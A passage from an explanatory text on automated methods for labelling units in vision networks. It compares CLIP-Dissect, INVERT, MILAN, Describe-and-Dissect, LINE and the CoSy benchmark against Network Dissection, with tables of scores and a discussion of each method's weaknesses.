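Cosine similarity over all the images is a simple way to compare the two sets of numbers, but it named only 10 per cent of output units correctly. The measure that Oikarinen and Weng adopted averaged 77 per cent. It uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most, and gives slightly more weight to those at the top. A word scores well if CLIP gives it a high probability for these images and a lower one for the top images of other units. Like Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect ignores weaker activations. When Oikarinen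 and Weng sampled images from the top 5 per cent for some of the most interpretable units, many showed things only slightly related to the label.

Two of the CLIP-Dissect tests used Network Dissection as a baseline. The first compared each method's labels for the output units of a ResNet-50 with the true ImageNet class names, scoring them by similarity in meaning. CLIP-Dissect scored 0.53 and Network Dissection 0.30, but Network Dissection often could not have given the right name, because Broden lacks many of the ImageNet class names.

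The second test was fairer. It used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, gave both methods Broden's images and concepts, and counted only the 267 classes that appear in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58 per cent of the units correctly and Network Dissection 44 per cent, even though only Network Dissection used Broden's annotations. But output units have no activation maps, so Network Dissection could not benefit from comparing where a unit activates with where a concept appears. Broden also averages only 38 images per scene, while Network Dissection's threshold of the top 0.5 per cent selects about 300, so it may have favoured common scenes over the correct ones.

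CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under 4 minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than 4 hours for Network Dissection.

CLIP-Dissect works on transformers because it needs only one number per image for each unit. In a late layer of ViT-B/16, Oikarinen and Weng found that the most interpretable units often responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although the network had learned from object labels. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to all 12 blocks of several ViTs, with 768 units per block, and found that the concepts progressed from colors in early layers to classes in later ones. It counts the different labels in each layer, much as Network Dissection counted unique detectors in 2017. But 768 is the width of a block's output, and no function acts on each number there separately, so other directions might have given clearer labels.

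Because CLIP-Dissect doesn't use locations, it can confuse a pattern with the objects that display it. It labelled one early unit "zebra", though the unit probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater", though that one probably responds to blue. It also missed that a third unit responded to white backgrounds. Masks would have helped with all three, because they show whether a unit also fires on striped shirts, blue cars or blank walls, and on which part of the image.

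Oikarinen and Weng also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each label matched the ten images that most activated its unit. The average was 3.57. Words picked at random from the list averaged 2.61, although in a much smaller sample, so the raters were evidently lenient.

### INVERT: ranking labelled images

Bykov and colleagues developed INVERT, which uses whole-image labels from people instead of masks or CLIP. It measures how well a unit's activation separates images with a concept from images without it. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it.

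Suppose a unit has activations of 5 and 2 on two dog photographs, and 3, 1 and 0 on three other photographs. Pairing each dog photograph with each of the others gives six pairs. The first dog photograph has the higher activation in all three of its pairs and the second in two, so the AUC is 5/6 = 0.83. A unit that couldn't distinguish dogs from other images would score about 0.5. Only the order of the activations matters, so INVERT needs no threshold and can handle negative values. It can also combine concepts into formulas using beam search.

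INVERT correctly named 73 to 87 per cent of the output units in the three ImageNet classifiers, compared with 19 to 20 per cent for Network Dissection. Its advantage mostly disappeared on the segmentation networks, where the units had maps that Network Dissection could use. INVERT scored 98.8 per cent against 95.1 per cent on one of these networks, and the two methods tied on the other.

Success on output units is also weak evidence that a method will work on hidden units, because output units are easy to name. Shi and colleagues correctly named 99.4 per cent of the output units in a ResNet-50 and a ViT using their simple baseline based on activation values.

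AUC can be misleadingly high for rare concepts. One unit in a ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3 per cent of 50,000 images. On average, an image of these vehicles activated the unit more strongly than 96 per cent of the other images did. The remaining 4 per cent is about 2,000 images, while only 150 images show the vehicles. IoU would count those 2,000 as false positives if they passed the threshold.

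For the same reason, INVERT tends to select a narrow class when concept size is unrestricted. Users can set a minimum size, which gives broader labels with a lower AUC. For the vehicle unit, requiring the concept to cover at least 1 per cent of the images reduced the AUC to 0.82.

INVERT also reports a significance test, which Network Dissection lacks. In one example from ViT-B/16's class token, a poor label failed the test and INVERT's labels passed. But INVERT picks the best of almost 1,500 ImageNet classes and broader categories. Even if none of them were related to the unit, more than 70 would pass by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so a single test that ignores this search is much too easy to pass.

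### Language models and image generators

The next group of methods generates a description of a unit and then tests it on new images. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which collects the images that activate a unit most, along with crops of their most active regions, and captions each one with a captioning model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, then generates five candidate labels from the captions. An image generator makes ten images for each label, and the method chooses a label based on how strongly its images activate the unit and how closely they resemble the unit's top images.

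In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, raters chose its label as the best one more than twice as often as the label from the best of the other methods, which included Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. Like the 2017 check, this kind of study mainly tests whether a label fits the images that activate a unit most strongly.

LINE, the 2026 method from Zaigrajew and colleagues, repeats this process. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet classes, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model takes the scores and generates a new concept, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also generates a broader concept that covers the top three, and the concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label.

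For one unit, LINE's scoreboard began with concepts such as "pool table" and "dumbbell". The search then found "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. A broader suggestion, "table-based exercise", scored lower but may describe more of what the unit responds to. If none of the starting concepts is related to the unit, the search can miss the right concept, as happened with a feature for graduation clothes. For a polysemantic unit, LINE may refine one meaning and never find the others.

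### Comparing the methods

Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy as a common test. It uses the same AUC as INVERT but compares generated pictures of a label with ordinary photographs. A score of 0.5 is chance. The true names of output units scored 0.98 or 0.99, and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49. The table gives the average score for 50 hidden units near the end of each network.

| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
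|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

MILAN did little better than chance, although its labels had been closest to people's descriptions in its own test. Kopf and colleagues attribute this partly to vague labels such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", which an image generator can hardly depict. The result also suggests that a label's similarity to human descriptions is a poor guide to whether it predicts what activates a unit. INVERT has some advantage in this test because it chooses labels by AUC. In a ResNet-18, scores were generally lower in earlier layers for every method tested.

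Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the test with LINE and Describe-and-Dissect. They added a second measure, the correlation between a unit's activations on real photos and SigLIP's score for how well the label fits each photo. These are the averages over six networks, with 100 units from each.

| Method | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
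| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

LINE's AUC is high partly because LINE searches for labels whose generated pictures activate the unit, and CoSy uses the same image generator. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but stayed above the others. AUC also fails some of the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues proposed. The correlation avoids the generator problem, and on that measure Describe-and-Dissect ranks second instead of last, despite a software bug that affected its results on transformers.

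All four correlations are tiny, and even LINE's accounts for only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in activations. Pictures of the labelled concept may activate a unit strongly, but most photographs don't contain that concept, so the label gives almost no information about the unit's response to them. Network Dissection's higher correlations in the comparison with weighted sums came from a different set-up, so they do not show that it is better. Neither CoSy nor the LINE study scored Network Dissection.

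Meissen and colleagues test a label by giving it to GPT-4.1, a multimodal language model, which uses it to predict which new images activate the feature. Half of the images do, so guessing scores about 50 per cent. For facial attributes such as glasses, GPT-4.1 scored 88 per cent with the true names and 85 to 88 with automatically written labels. For features found by sparse autoencoders, whose true meaning is unknown, it reached only about 70 per cent on tissue samples and 71 on satellite images with the best settings. Even these figures may be too high, because GPT-4.1 also wrote these labels.

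The images that activated a feature most strongly were often a bad source of labels. In tissue samples, using only these images reduced the score from about 70 to 64 per cent. Meissen and colleagues note, for example, that a feature for pale staining may respond most strongly to empty slides. A label based on those slides would describe them correctly but would not mention pale staining.

### What replaced the masks

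| Method | Human labelling needed | Compares locations? | Other models it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (2017) | Masks for every concept | Yes | None |
| MILAN | Descriptions of units, for training | Only to select regions | Captioning network |
| CLIP-Dissect | None | No | CLIP |
| INVERT | Labels for whole images | No | None |
| Describe-and-Dissect | None | Only to crop images | Captioning, language, image-text and image generation models |
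| LINE | Labels for the starting images | No | Language and image generation models |

The newer methods can label units in almost any architecture, and all except INVERT can use concepts for which nobody has labelled images. But none of them tests whether a unit is active on the concept and inactive on the rest of the image. MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect use active regions only to decide what to describe. If a unit responds to the grass under cows, MILAN might label it "grass" based on its active region, but neither method would measure how much of the grass that region covers.

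Their scores are also harder to check. Anyone can check an IoU of 0.06 by laying a unit's mask over a dog's outline and counting pixels, but CLIP-Dissect's similarity score has no such direct meaning. Oikarinen and Weng suggested a cut-off of 0.16 because people rated the labels of units above it well, and by that standard 70 to 78 per cent of the units in two ResNets were interpretable. These percentages can't be compared with the number of concept detectors in Network Dissection, and the cut-off might need to change with a different version of CLIP.

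Relying on another model can also introduce its mistakes. Oikarinen and Weng labelled a ResNet-50's output units using a set of images with no dogs or birds, and CLIP-Dissect still found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the exact species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection could not have found these labels, because the IoU is zero for any concept missing from the images. But CLIP-Dissect found them through CLIP's associations between words and pictures, and where those associations are wrong, the images would not reveal the error. The risk is greatest in specialist fields such as medical imaging, where Zaigrajew and colleagues warn that language models and image generators may not understand the concepts. INVERT avoids this risk but requires images that people have labelled.
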